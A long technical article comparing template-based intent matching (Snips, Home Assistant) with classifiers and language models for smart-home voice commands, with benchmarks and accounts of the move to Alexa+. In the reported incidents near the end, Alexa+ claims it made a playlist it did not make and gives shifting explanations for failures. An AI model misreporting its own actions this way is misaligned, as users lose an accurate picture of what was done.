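Commercial platforms moved to trained classifiers, but some open-source projects kept written patterns and ran them before a trained model. Snips, a company in Paris, did this for voice assistants that worked without an internet connection. Home Assistant does it for its built-in commands. Only Home Assistant is still in active development. Snips' code last changed in May 2023, according to ecosyste.ms, although Automotive Grade Linux, which makes open-source software for cars, hosts a copy of the parser.

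### Patterns built from example sentences

A Snips developer writes example sentences and marks the details in them, much as on Dialogflow or Alexa. Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018), in *Snips Voice Platform*, use the example "set the kitchen lights to blue", with "kitchen" marked as a room and "blue" as a colour. If the developer has listed three rooms and three colours, the program builds this pattern:

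`set the (kitchen|hall|bedroom) lights to (blue|yellow|red)`

One example now covers nine sentences. The pattern is a *regular expression*, a notation for text patterns that most programming languages support.

Before comparing anything, the program puts the text into a standard form, which is called *normalisation*. Snips removes punctuation and spells out amounts, turning "$25" into "twenty five dollars", because a speech recogniser outputs words. The deterministic parser also ignores capital letters and blanks out *stop words*, very common words such as "the". It does this to both the examples and the request, so "set kitchen lights to blue" matches too. Apart from stop words, the pattern has to match the whole request, so "Set the kitchen lights to blue and dim them" fails.

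Early versions wrote every room and colour into the pattern, which made some patterns very long. An older edition of Snips' *API reference* sets default limits of 50 queries and 200 entities to avoid an "explosion in time and memory". The code in the Automotive Grade Linux copy first replaces each detail with a label, so the request becomes "set the %ROOM% lights to %COLOR%" and the pattern stays short no matter how many rooms there are.

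A request can match patterns from more than one intent. Suppose a developer gives a lighting-scene intent the plain example "turn on the kitchen lights" and gives a general intent the same example with "kitchen" marked as a room slot. Snips gives each match a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + number of slots), which favors matches with fewer slots, and divides each weight by the total. The scene intent gets 1 and the general intent gets 1/2, so their shares are two thirds and one third, and the parser returns the scene intent. If both matches had one slot, each would have a share of one half, and the parser would return nothing because it requires more than half.

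This parser may return nothing for a sentence the developer wrote, because the code discards any pattern that occurs under two intents and drops patterns beyond the limit. These are exceptions to the guarantee, described by Coucke and colleagues, that the parser gets every training example right. Returning nothing is usually safer than taking a wrong action.

When the deterministic parser finds nothing, Snips runs a second, *probabilistic* parser. A classifier chooses the intent, and another model labels each word, for example marking "living" and "room" as the two halves of a room name. Coucke and colleagues also tried larger neural networks, but these gave no significant gain with the few hundred examples a typical developer has. The deterministic parser runs first because, according to the current edition of Snips' *API reference*, it has very good precision (its matches are nearly always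 right) but low recall (it misses many requests it should handle).

### What one template covers

Home Assistant's contributors write the patterns that its matcher, Hassil, uses. Home Assistant's *Year of the Voice* (2023) introduced Hassil with basic commands in 22 languages, a month after the project began collecting sentences from volunteers. Hassil's *Template Syntax* traces the pattern notation through Rhasspy, an older offline voice assistant, to a format for speech-recognition grammars.

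Consider a home with 12 named devices and this template:

`(turn|switch) (on|off) [the] {name} [light|lights]`

| Part | Choices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | turn, switch | 2 |
| Direction | on, off | 2 |
| Article | the, or nothing | 2 |
| Ending | light, lights, or nothing | 3 |
| Device | any name on the list | 12 |

Without the name, the template has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 forms, so 12 names give 288 sentences. In Home Assistant, turning on and turning off are separate intents, so a contributor would write two templates with 144 sentences each. An optional "please" at the start would double the total to 576. A number slot increases the count much more. The template `set [the] {name} brightness to {brightness} percent` accepts every whole percentage from 0 to 100, which makes 2 × 12 × 101 = 2,424 sentences.

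Many of the 288 are sentences nobody would say, such as "switch off the desk lamp lights", so a large total is weak evidence of broad coverage. In a thread on Home Assistant's forum, *Why "Prefer handling commands locally" increases the time from ~2.5s to ~52s?*, a contributor counted about 14 million built-in sentences for English, 160 million for Romanian and 796 million for French. The French total is so much larger because the French templates have more optional words and alternatives, which multiply the number of possible sentences.

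voice2json, another open-source tool for voice commands, avoids writing out all these sentences by turning templates into a *finite state transducer*, a network of points joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a word, and the program matches a request by following the arrows from start to end. The template above needs only 19 labelled arrows if each device name counts as one: two verbs, "on" and "off", "the", 12 names, "light" and "lights". Rhasspy's *Intent Recognition* says that its recogniser of this type can search millions of sentences in milliseconds.

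The household supplies the list of names, and people have to say each name exactly as it appears there, according to Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist*. A family that uses two names for the same lamp can add the second as an alias. Lights are on the list by default, but the household has to add locks by hand, according to Home Assistant's *On device wake word on ESP32-S3 is here* (2024). The matcher can't unlock a door that isn't on the list, even if it misreads a request.

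Contributors write the other lists. In Home Assistant, a list can pair what people say with the value the program needs, so that a Dutch speaker's "rood" becomes "red" and "maximum" becomes 100. Contributors can also name a group of alternatives and reuse it, such as `<the>` for "the", "my" or "our". Home Assistant advises against putting one group inside another, because readers then have to follow a chain of definitions to see what a template accepts.

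### Requests that the template misses

"Turn the desk lamp on" contains only words from the template, but it doesn't match because "on" comes after the name. A second template with the direction at the end would fix this and add another 288 sentences. "Put the desk lamp on" would need a new verb, and "I can't see a thing in here" would need its own template.

Some developers think such gaps are few. PriVoice's *Intent Processing*, the documentation of another voice assistant, estimates that simple commands and questions have fewer than 100 to 200 grammatical patterns, since "there are only so many ways to say 'turn on the light'". The estimate may be right about grammar, but it leaves out vocabulary, which caused many of Phoenix's failures on flight requests. PriVoice analyses "close the living room window" as a verb followed by a noun phrase. "Kill the kitchen lights" has the same structure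 and needs no new pattern, but PriVoice acts on it only if a developer has registered the verb "kill" for lights. Otherwise it passes the request to its fallback.

Coucke and colleagues found it easy to write up to 50 examples of an intent by hand, but nearly impossible to think of hundreds that were really different, so they paid people online to write them. Each worker received an intent and its details, such as switching on the bedroom lights, and wrote a request like "I want lights in the bedroom right now!" At least two of three other workers then had to approve the sentence. Snips used the sentences to train its parsers, but a template writer could use the same method to find missing phrasings.

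### A command that should not match

A program can match more phrasings by ignoring words it doesn't recognise. Rhasspy lists two recognisers that do this. Suppose a matcher looks only for "turn on" and a device name. It will turn on the lamp when someone says "please turn on the desk lamp", but also when they say "don't turn on the desk lamp", because it ignores both "please" and "don't".

The strict template gets this right, because it has no place for "don't" and so doesn't match. But it would make the same mistake if a contributor put "don't" on the list of words to skip. Removing stop words carries a similar risk, since many general-purpose stop word lists include "not".

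A strict template also can't catch errors made earlier, in speech recognition. Home Intent, a voice assistant built on Rhasspy, uses a recogniser that knows only the words in its own command sentences. Home Intent's *So, how well does it work?* reports that the device always tries to do something when background noise wakes it by mistake, and might set a random timer or turn the foyer light fuchsia. The matcher can't reject the text because it is already a valid command.

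Snips tried to prevent this by estimating the probability that the recogniser had identified each word correctly. It replaced doubtful words with a marker for "unknown" and parsed the rest. This stops noise from turning into a command if most of the words score badly. But if the recogniser has never learned "don't", the marker may replace that word too, and the parser then parses only the rest of the sentence.

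### Fuzzy matching

Since September 2025, Home Assistant has had a matcher that accepts extra words and other phrasings. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 11* (2025) says it worked only in English at first. hassil's *Fuzzy Matching* explains the method. The strict template `set lights to (red|green|blue)` doesn't match "red lights". The fuzzy matcher instead uses the templates as training text. For each intent, it calculates how likely each word is after the three words before it, and a request scores well if its word sequences are similar to those in that intent's templates.

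The documentation works through "set office lights to 50" in a home that has a light named "office lights". The program first finds every phrase that could fill a slot. "Office" could be an area, "office lights" could be a device, and 50 could be a brightness, a temperature or the position of a blind. It then lists the possible readings and removes those that make no sense, such as setting the position of a lamp. Three remain:

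| Reading | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Set all the lights in the office to 50 per cent | Scores about as well as the next reading |
| Set the device "office lights" to 50 per cent | Wins, because the program prefers device names |
| Set the temperature in the office to 50 | Scores badly, because "lights" never occurs in the temperature templates |

The preference for device names applies elsewhere in Home Assistant too. It resolves the ambiguity, but possibly not as the speaker wanted. If the office has three lamps and one is named "office lights", a command for the office lights will change only that lamp.

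To reduce false matches, the fuzzy matcher reports no match if the best readings from two intents score almost the same, and it always rejects a device name on its own. Without these limits, "garage door" and "garage door the" could have different effects, because a stray word would change the scores slightly. Home Assistant also trains separate models for lights and for things that open. One intent covers both turning on a lamp and opening a blind, so "open the office lights" might otherwise turn them on.

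This matcher is deterministic because it makes no random choices, but it is also a trained model. Adding a template can now change the scores of requests that the template doesn't match, so a contributor can no longer tell from the template alone which sentences it will affect. Unknown words lower a reading's score but don't rule it out, so negated commands are worth testing. Home Assistant requires at least one test sentence for every template, which checks that good requests are accepted but not that bad ones are rejected.

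### Dates, numbers and colours

After a parser finds the words "in three hours", it still has to convert them into a time. Snips does this as a last step, turning "tomorrow evening" into a date and hour that a program can use. Open Voice OS, the voice assistant that JarbasAl works on, has a separate rule-based program for each kind of value. These programs run after another component has chosen the intent, so the program for dates receives only text that is likely to contain a date.

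JarbasAl gives the example "In three hours, the light should be set to cyan at fifty percent brightness". The date parser adds three hours to the current time, the colour parser looks up the code for cyan, and the number parser converts "fifty percent" to 0.5. The rules differ by language, because "billion" means a thousand million in English but a million million in French and German.

Written rules work better for numbers and dates than for whole requests. Numbers follow a regular system, so a few rules can cover all of them, but no rule predicts that people will say "kill the lights". Dates are less regular. On a Wednesday, some English speakers use "next Friday" to mean the day after tomorrow, and others use it to mean nine days away. A date parser always picks the same meaning, so it will be consistently wrong for some users.

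### Speed, memory and hardware

The projects' own measurements show that parsing takes little time even on cheap hardware such as the Raspberry Pi in the table, a small computer that many people use to run Home Assistant. The Snips figures come from Coucke and colleagues, and the rest from Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025).

| Program | Job | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
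| Snips | Text to intent and slots | MacBook Pro, 2.5 GHz | 1.3 ms |
| Snips | Text to intent and slots | Raspberry Pi 3 | 60 ms |
| Snips | Text to intent and slots | Raspberry Pi Zero | 220 ms |
| Speech-to-Phrase | Speech to text | Raspberry Pi 5 | 150 ms |
| Speech-to-Phrase | Speech to text | Raspberry Pi 4 | Under 1 second |
| Whisper | Speech to text | Raspberry Pi 4 | At least 5 seconds |

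Snips' models took a few hundred kilobytes to a few megabytes of memory in this fast version, which the company wrote in the programming language Rust. The Snips Python library, which most developers would have tried first, typically uses 100 to 200 megabytes.

Speech recognition can take far longer than parsing. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper can transcribe almost anything, whereas Speech-to-Phrase, the fastest recogniser, recognises only a set of phrases that it builds from the household's devices and rooms. It can't handle shopping lists or other commands with free text, and Home Assistant does not intend it for use with language models. A device that uses Speech-to-Phrase can't fall back on a language model, because requests outside that set are never transcribed. Since October 2025, one device has been able to respond to two wake words, so a family can use "Okay Nabu" for quick local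 commands and "Hey Jarvis" for a language model.

Matching text against templates can also be slow. In the forum thread with the sentence counts, a user asked in Romanian whether a chess player can still castle after moving the king forward and back. A language model alone answered in 1.5 to 3 seconds. When Home Assistant tried its templates first, the answer took 43 to 59 seconds, and the web page lost its connection while waiting. According to a log, Home Assistant spent 51 seconds on 6,652 regular-expression checks, a filter meant to rule out templates quickly. One of the developers suggested turning the filter off, and the time fell to about 6 seconds.

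This may be a rare case, since a Home Assistant contributor with a much faster computer couldn't reproduce the delay, and the user saw no delay in English. But the user had asked about chess, which no template covered. A matcher that tries its templates one after another has to go through all of them before it can tell that none match. Home Assistant has since replaced the filter with a check for words that a template requires.

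### Templates first, a language model on a miss

If no template matches, Snips' deterministic parser returns an empty result. Home Assistant responds with a general apology or a more specific message. For example, a request that names an unknown room gets "Sorry, I am not aware of any area called attic", so the speaker knows which word to change.

Home Assistant added its "prefer handling commands locally" setting because language models were receiving many simple commands, which slowed replies and used up tokens. According to a user's answer in the forum thread *Assist skip word*, the template matcher works on a copy of the sentence with words such as "please" removed, while the model gets the original. The developers then found that the model also needed the history of commands the matcher had handled. For example, the matcher handles "Add milk to my shopping list", and the model can interpret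 "Add rice" only if it has received the earlier command. Home Assistant now shares this history with the model.

A short calculation shows when this order improves accuracy. Let c be the coverage of the templates and p the share of matched requests that they handle correctly. Let q be the model's accuracy on those same requests and f its accuracy on the rest. Then the success rates are:

- Templates alone: cp
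- Language model alone: cq + (1 − c)f
- Templates first, then the model: cp + (1 − c)f

The hybrid's success rate is higher than the model's alone by c(p − q), where c is the share of requests the templates match, p is the templates' accuracy on those requests and q is the model's accuracy on the same requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that c is 0.80, p is 0.99 and q is 0.96, and that the model gets 90 per cent of the remaining requests right. Out of 1,000 requests, the templates match 800 and get 8 of them wrong, where the model would have got 32 wrong. Both systems send the other 200 to the model, which gets 20 wrong. The hybrid therefore succeeds 97.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.8 per cent for the model alone and 79.2 per cent for the templates alone.

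The model's accuracy on unmatched requests, f, cancels out of the comparison, so the gain depends only on the requests the templates catch. If a better model raised q to 0.995, the hybrid would be 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the model alone, and its remaining advantages would be speed and cost. The same calculation applies to each new template. If one catches 50 more requests in every 1,000 and handles 44 of them correctly, when the model would have handled 46, coverage rises by five percentage points but overall accuracy falls slightly.

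Speed works in a similar way. If matching takes 0.06 seconds, as on Snips' Raspberry Pi 3, and the model takes 2.5 seconds, the hybrid's average at 80 per cent coverage is 0.06 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.56 seconds. But if every miss took 52 seconds, as the chess question did, the average would be more than 10 seconds even if matching took no time.

The formula assumes that every request goes through the templates first, but Home Assistant users have reported cases where this doesn't happen. In *"Prefer handling commands locally" during continued conversation*, a user found that once the model had started a conversation, Home Assistant no longer tried the templates for later commands. In *Conversation agent ignoring "Prefer handling locally"*, another user asked for the attic temperature. The templates alone answered at once, but with a language model attached, the answer took 30 seconds and was wrong.

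Conversely, a template can match a request that the user meant for the model. *Route all Home Assistant voice to a custom agent* describes a setup meant to send every spoken request to a language model running at home, but the built-in commands intercepted some of them. A request that matches a template never reaches the model, so the model cannot correct a wrong match.

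## Do rules or neural models handle narrow tasks more accurately?

Running templates ahead of a language model improves accuracy only if the templates handle the requests they match better than the model would. Few researchers have measured this. Most have compared rules with one kind of neural model, or neural models only with each other.

### Learning from 150 examples

In *Can rule-based chatbots outperform Neural models without pre-training in Small Data Situations?* (2021), Dihyat and Hough built two chatbots for the IT help desk at Queen Mary University of London. They collected 200 questions from chat transcripts and paired each with an answer, drawn from the university's help pages where these covered the problem. They used 150 pairs to build both chatbots and kept 50 for testing.

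The rule-based chatbot used AIML, the format behind A.L.I.C.E. It had ten files of about 12 categories each. Eight covered help desk subjects, such as logins and passwords, and the other two came from A.L.I.C.E. The other chatbot was a *sequence-to-sequence* network, which converts a question into numbers and then writes a reply one word at a time. It learned only from the same 150 pairs.

The AIML chatbot successfully handled 29 of the 50 test questions (58 per cent) and the network 21 (42 per cent). Dihyat and Hough, who had built both chatbots, judged the replies themselves and agreed on 97 of the 100. A gap of eight questions in a test this small could easily be chance.

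A training set this small favours rules. The network had 963,135 parameters and had to learn both how English works and what to reply from 150 examples. A person writing an AIML pattern already knows that "can't sign in" and "login fails" describe the same problem. The network's task was also harder than necessary, because it had to generate each answer when the help desk only needed it to select the right stored answer.

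*Pre-trained* models first learn from a huge body of general text, so the examples only have to teach them the task. Dihyat and Hough left these models to later work. Pre-training did not always help at first. *A Comparison of LSTM and BERT* (2020) reports that on a small chatbot dataset, a simple network trained from scratch did significantly better than Google's pre-trained BERT. A handful of examples could still be too few in 2026, when Rodrigues and Vas tested a method that gives each request the intent of the most similar example, as measured by a pre-trained model. With five examples per intent, it labelled 28.1 per cent of flight questions correctly and 64.2 per cent of requests in a broader test.

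A language model can work from a list of intents with no labelled examples. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that trained classifiers need about 100 labelled examples on average to match a language model used this way, and can need thousands to beat one on yes-or-no tasks. A developer with 150 examples therefore has a third option, using a language model without labelled examples, which Dihyat and Hough didn't test.

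An older benchmark from Snips also shows how much the number of examples mattered. In June 2017, Coucke and colleagues compared their parser with four commercial services on seven intents, such as booking a restaurant. The scores below are F1 scores for finding slots. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R) and has a maximum of 1.

| Service | 70 training queries | 2,000 training queries |
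|---|---|---|
| Snips | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Wit.ai (Facebook) | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| API.ai (now Dialogflow) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| LUIS (Microsoft) | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Alexa | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Snips ran this test on its own data. On a benchmark that other researchers designed, LUIS came first with 0.92 and Snips second with 0.88. The test queries were new, so Snips' trained parser probably handled most of them, and neither result measures rules alone.

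### Accuracy on matched requests and on all requests

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) used a language model, Kimi K2, to write the rules. The model received labelled questions from bank customers, wrote regular expressions for five intents, and revised them after seeing their mistakes. The finished rules then ran on the 200 test questions without the model.

The 126 rules matched 125 of the 200 questions and labelled 122 of those correctly, an accuracy of 97.6 per cent on the questions they matched and 61 per cent on all 200. Kimi K2 got 98 per cent right when asked to label the questions directly, and a simple classifier got 95 per cent.

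The rules and the language model are best compared on the 125 questions the rules matched. The rules got three of these wrong. Kovács and colleagues don't report Kimi K2's score on them, but it made four mistakes on the whole 200-question test, so it got at most four of the 125 wrong. A hybrid that tried the rules first and sent the remaining questions to Kimi K2 would get between 193 and 197 of the 200 right, compared with 196 for Kimi K2 alone, and would make 62.5 per cent fewer calls to the model.

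Better rules can close some of the gap in coverage. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, ask a small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for one rule at a time. After each rule, their program gives more importance to the examples the rules so far get wrong and shows the model a new sample. Each rule gets a weight of about ½ ln(p/q), where p and q are the weighted shares of examples it matches correctly and wrongly. A rule with p = 0.20 and q = 0.02 gets a weight of 1.15, and one with p = 0.20 and q = 0.10 gets 0.35. To label a new question, the program adds up the weights of the rules that match.

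With 200 training examples, these rules mislabelled 8.0 per cent of the same bank questions. RuleChef, using the same small model, mislabelled at least 34.9 per cent with 100 or more examples. Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison 50 times with different samples and training sizes, and their method was more accurate every time. The rules' 92 per cent accuracy was close to the 95 per cent that Kovács and colleagues measured for the classifier, but the rules had only five intents to tell apart, and every question belonged to one of them.

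Part of the advantage comes from the knowledge of English that the language model gained in pre-training. On five tests of spam and sentiment, Kumar and colleagues compared the language model's rules with those of a conventional search program that could use the same words. With 750 training examples, the language model's rules had an error rate of 16.4 per cent and the search program's 26.0 per cent.

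In a test on European court decisions, Kovács and colleagues found that their regular expressions identified dates, quantities and case numbers better than directly prompting a language model did. Prompting was better for names of people, organisations and places, which have no fixed form. The rules took 0.6 milliseconds per passage and the language model about 1,500.

The clearest test of hand-written patterns on real user input comes from a French university course on database design. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (Brisson, Segarra and Smits, 2026) describes a chatbot that identifies the intent of each question, such as asking for a definition or an explanation, and the concept it concerns, from a list of 43. The patterns give each intent points for features of the question, such as three for an action verb and five for a telling sentence structure.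 The detector answers only when exactly one intent reaches three points.

The instructor wrote 96 test questions, and 24 students supplied 195 real ones over three weeks. On the instructor's questions, the patterns recognised intents with an average F1 of 0.66, against 0.60 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a difference that could be due to chance. On the students' questions, the patterns scored 0.62 and Gemini 0.81.

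The students asked for explanations in 44 per cent of their questions, compared with 25 per cent in the instructor's set. The patterns found only 9 per cent of these requests because they needed an explicit instruction such as "explain", but every question they labelled "explain" was labelled correctly. The table gives the results on the students' questions for intent and concept together. The third column is calculated from the published precision and F1.

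| Method | Questions it answered | Right when it answered | Correct pairs it found | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 32% | 73% | 23% | 50 ms |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 60% | 78% | 621 ms |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 18% | 38% | 4,287 ms |
| OpenRouter's free service | 81% | 40% | 50% | 8,024 ms |

Brisson and colleagues ran the patterns first and sent only the unmatched questions to Gemini. This saved about a third of the calls but lowered F1 from 0.68 to 0.64 because the patterns, although more precise than Gemini, made mistakes on questions that Gemini would have got right. Gemini's 60 per cent covers nearly all the questions, including the hard ones that the patterns skipped, so it gives little indication of how well Gemini did on the easier ones that they matched. The hybrid formula from the previous section needs the model's accuracy on the matched requests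 alone.

The patterns gave no answer to 133 of the 195 questions. Silence was the right response to 37 of those, which were social or off-topic messages, but the other 96 were mostly genuine questions about the course. Brisson and colleagues argue that a tutor should ask a student to rephrase rather than confidently teach the wrong thing, and by that standard Mistral was the worst choice.

The study covers only one course and only models that were free to use, and the course's instructor also labelled the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was already old by 2026, and a newer model would probably have beaten the patterns by a wider margin.

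### Classifiers, language models and requests outside the list

Rodrigues and Vas ran a larger comparison without hand-written rules. They tested a simple classifier that weights single words and pairs of words, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 given only a list of labels. One test used 893 flight questions from the ATIS collection. The other was CLINC150, the 150-intent test by Larson and colleagues, with 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests.

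| Measure | Word-based classifier | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight questions right | 95.2% | 95.9% | 84.1% |
| All CLINC150 requests right | 80.9% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| In-scope requests right | 90.7% | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope requests caught | 36.4% | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Median time per request | Under 0.1 ms | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |
| Price per 1,000 requests | None | None | $0.25 |

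Even the simplest classifier beat the language model by 11 points on the flight questions, which are the narrow task. But the classifiers were trained on 4,978 labelled questions, and 71 per cent of the test questions had the same label, "flight". ATIS also has odd combined labels such as "flight+airfare", and Claude often returned a plausible combination that wasn't on the list, which counted as an error. A few examples in the prompt would probably have helped.

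RoBERTa and Claude scored about the same overall on CLINC150, but RoBERTa assigned an intent to far more out-of-scope requests. The published scores imply that Claude rejected roughly 160 valid requests and RoBERTa only about 10. A developer might accept the extra rejections to keep a program that transfers money from acting on requests it should have rejected, but perhaps not for a program that plays music.

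*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares a trained classifier with Jev, a *decision model*, which scores a list of options instead of writing text. The classifier learned from 11,274 labelled requests in Portuguese and was 97.3 per cent accurate, 2.6 points more than Jev, which had no labels. The classifier answered in 11.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

On a harder set of requests, both lost four to five points. Given empty text in place of each request, two trained classifiers still picked the right intent for 44 and 37 per cent of the hard items, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They had learned which intents were common, which accounts for their lead over Jev on the hard items. That knowledge could become misleading if users' habits change.

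Speech recognition errors also affect the comparison. Rodrigues and Vas turned 120 requests into synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the result. At the highest noise level, the word-based classifier's accuracy fell from 92.5 to 80.0 per cent and Claude's from 98.3 to 92.5 per cent. They did not test RoBERTa this way, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain with a better classifier.

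Claude's median time was 981 milliseconds, about 400 times RoBERTa's, and the slowest 5 per cent of calls took at least 1.8 seconds. At $0.25 per 1,000 requests, a household making 200 requests a week would pay about $2.60 a year, while a company making ten million requests a day would pay $2,500 daily.

Developers can send only the doubtful requests to a language model. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a classifier passes on a request, along with its few best guesses, when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The language model picks one of the guesses or answers "out of scope". The method trains the language model without any out-of-scope examples by using each labelled request twice, once with the correct intent among the choices and once with only wrong ones, where the right answer is "out of scope". *Detecting Churn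 Intent in Customer Chatbots* cites an earlier result for this kind of routing, in which a classifier and language model together came within about 2 per cent of the language model's accuracy in half the time.

Evidence on consistency is thinner. Rodrigues and Vas report Claude's accuracy but not how often it gives the same label to a repeated request, and Brisson and colleagues don't report this for their three models either. Rules are consistent once written, but a language model that writes them may produce a different set each time. When Kovács and colleagues repeated some of their runs on court decisions, the F1 score of the finished rules varied by about three points, even for details with a regular form. Their bank result comes from a single run.

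### Commands for a house

The most thorough recent test of smart-home commands is *Trail* (2026), by Masood, Vasisht and Gupta. Their program, also called Trail, runs a small decision model in the home. Given "dim the living room light to 40%", it chooses a room, then a device in that room, then an operation, using the home's own list of devices each time. It multiplies the three probabilities and refuses the request if the product is below 0.27. For example, it would refuse if the probabilities were 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, because their product is 0.26. If it accepts the request, ordinary code reads the "40", or works out that two degrees cooler than 21 is 19.

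Masood and colleagues tested Trail on 14,166 requests in 100 simulated homes, and counted a request as right only if every action in it was right. GPT-5 had reworded most of the requests to sound less complete. The table compares Trail with two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. One was trained on about 22,000 other requests of the same kind, and the other was given only a prompt.

| Wording | Trail | Trained Qwen | Prompted Qwen |
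|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with every detail | 99.4% | 99.8% | 78.8% |
| Colloquial, with every detail | 88.5% | 91.3% | 42.4% |
| Device only implied | 81.7% | 86.5% | 44.2% |
| Only the goal stated | 70.3% | 77.1% | 19.6% |

The trained systems make almost no mistakes on the original requests, but hand-written rules could probably match nearly all of these too, because they came from sentence templates. On the colloquial requests, strict templates would often find no match, while the trained models would sometimes act wrongly. The test didn't include a template-matching system, so we can't tell which would serve a household better.

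A second test changed the homes, the devices or the commands they accept. The trained Qwen model dropped from 89.7 to 69.8 per cent, while Trail dropped only from 86.2 to 85.3. Much of Trail's advantage came from the parts of the task it gives to fixed code and lists. On requests to change a setting by a stated amount, where the answer depends on the current value, Trail got 99.5 per cent right and the best rival got 47.5 per cent. When the home's list didn't show whether a device could do what the user asked, Trail correctly refused 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 24.5 per cent for the trained Qwen.

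Trail was also quick, taking a median of 0.17 seconds per request on a graphics card, about a third of the trained Qwen's time. But it got only 68.5 per cent right in unfamiliar homes with new kinds of room and device. These results cover only small models that can run at home.

People also shorten commands as they repeat them. *PEC-Home* (2026) tests progressively shorter requests, and none of its language models reliably carried out the shortened ones on their own. Larger models did better with slightly shortened commands, but their advantage soon faded as the commands got shorter. Even with access to the earlier conversation, the models did worse than they did on complete commands. A template has the same difficulty, since it can match a two-word command only if someone has decided in advance what those words mean.

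Some designs use deterministic rules to check a language model's output. *Speaking to the Edge* (Hewitt, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, describes a voice assistant that runs entirely at home. A language model interprets the command, and a "gatekeeper" of fixed rules validates the result. Hewitt put the model first because older rule-based systems worked acceptably in controlled conditions but failed rapidly when commands varied.

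A gatekeeper can block impossible or forbidden actions, but it cannot detect when a permitted action is the wrong one. Most of the unwanted calls in the test by Kasnesis and colleagues, for example, named a real device. The thesis shows that such an assistant is feasible, but not that it is more accurate than templates.

In *Comparing Rule-based and LLM-based Methods to Enable Active Robot Assistant Conversations*, Leusmann, Wang and Mayer (2024) compare the two approaches by argument, without reporting measurements. They expect rules to excel at structured tasks such as commands, because rules are predictable and give users control, and language models to excel in changing conversations. They propose a study in which people use a robot with each method and rate their trust in it and their sense of control, neither of which measures accuracy.

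Nobody seems to have published a fair test of the light-switch case. A fair test would run a mature set of templates, such as Home Assistant's, and a current language model on the same unscripted requests from real households, and score the requests that the templates match separately from the rest. Home Assistant's own tests can't settle the question, because contributors write both the templates and the sentences that test them.

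## What happened when working systems moved from scripts to language models?

In 2025 Amazon and Google began replacing their home voice assistants with new ones built on language models. Salesforce, which sells software for handling customers, had started the same change in customer service a few months earlier. Unlike the laboratory comparisons, these launches involved real users who asked for whatever they wanted, but they are poor experiments. When Amazon changed how Alexa interprets requests, for example, it also changed the price and connected Alexa to services such as Uber and Ticketmaster, so a failure may have nothing to do with the language model. Reviewers also seldom had the old assistant running beside the new one. Mental health is the exception, because researchers there have run randomised trials of both scripted and generative chatbots.

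### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, had a routine that made her Bosch coffee machine brew a cup when she asked Alexa for one. After she switched to Alexa+, Amazon's new assistant, the routine often failed, and Alexa+ gave a different reason almost every time. Her December 2025 report, reprinted in Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), describes the same inconsistency with lights, timers, weather and music. The old Alexa and Google Assistant had generally turned on the lights if the user said their exact name.

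Alexa+ was better at other things. When Tuohy told it "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", it lowered the lights and turned up the heating, which the old Alexa could not have worked out from one sentence. It managed her calendar better and let her set up routines by voice, although it ran them less reliably. She named it her smart-home software of the year despite its trouble with the coffee.

Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, gave Tuohy two explanations. The older assistants were "template matchers", which looked for a keyword followed by one to three more words, such as "play radio" and then the name of a station. A language model accepts far more ways of phrasing a request, so it can misinterpret one in more ways, and its random choices mean the same request can turn out differently from one day to the next. It also has to write a complete function call for the device,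 and it can make mistakes there too.

The first explanation fits Home Assistant's templates better than it fits the old Alexa, which already used trained models. The old assistants probably had an advantage after they interpreted a request, because each intent ran one piece of code that somebody had written and tested, whereas Alexa+ may combine several services in an order nobody has tried. Riedl's second explanation also covers fewer errors than it seems to, because a schema can rule out badly formed calls but not calls that specify the wrong lamp.

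Dhruv Jain of the University of Michigan, whose own research also found the newer assistants less reliable, told Tuohy that they would never be as accurate as the old technology. He described a choice between a wider range of abilities and a "100 percent accurate non-probabilistic model". No commercial assistant had ever been that accurate, and the old ones had trouble with unexpected phrasings, as any system with a fixed list does. But 100 per cent is a reasonable target for the coffee routine. The person who chose the phrase is the person who says it, so the program doesn't have to handle the ways a stranger might ask for coffee. It only has to compare the words with the ones it has stored.

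Riedl thought the companies accepted the loss because they wanted assistants that could chain services together and plan the steps as they went, which a fixed list of intents cannot do. He also said nobody had really worked out how to train a model to recognise when it should be precise and when it can be inventive, and an assistant that sets alarms and tells bedtime stories needs to be both.

### A test of 135 tasks

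In August 2026 the technology reviewer David Pogue published *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the largest test of Alexa+ by one person. He reports that Alexa+ got about half of 135 tasks right. Calendar commands and ordering an Uber worked flawlessly. Many of the failures had little to do with interpreting a sentence.

| Task | What Alexa+ did | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Play "Take Five" by Dave Brubeck | Played two other pieces, then silence, while announcing the right one | Alexa+ had his Spotify account down as a free one, which can't play chosen songs |
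| Make a playlist of Broadway opening numbers | Played random songs, then a finale, and said it had made a new list | The feature works only with Amazon Music |
| Give the price of a MacBook Neo | Said $639 while the screen showed $696 | The spoken figure did not come from the page on the screen |
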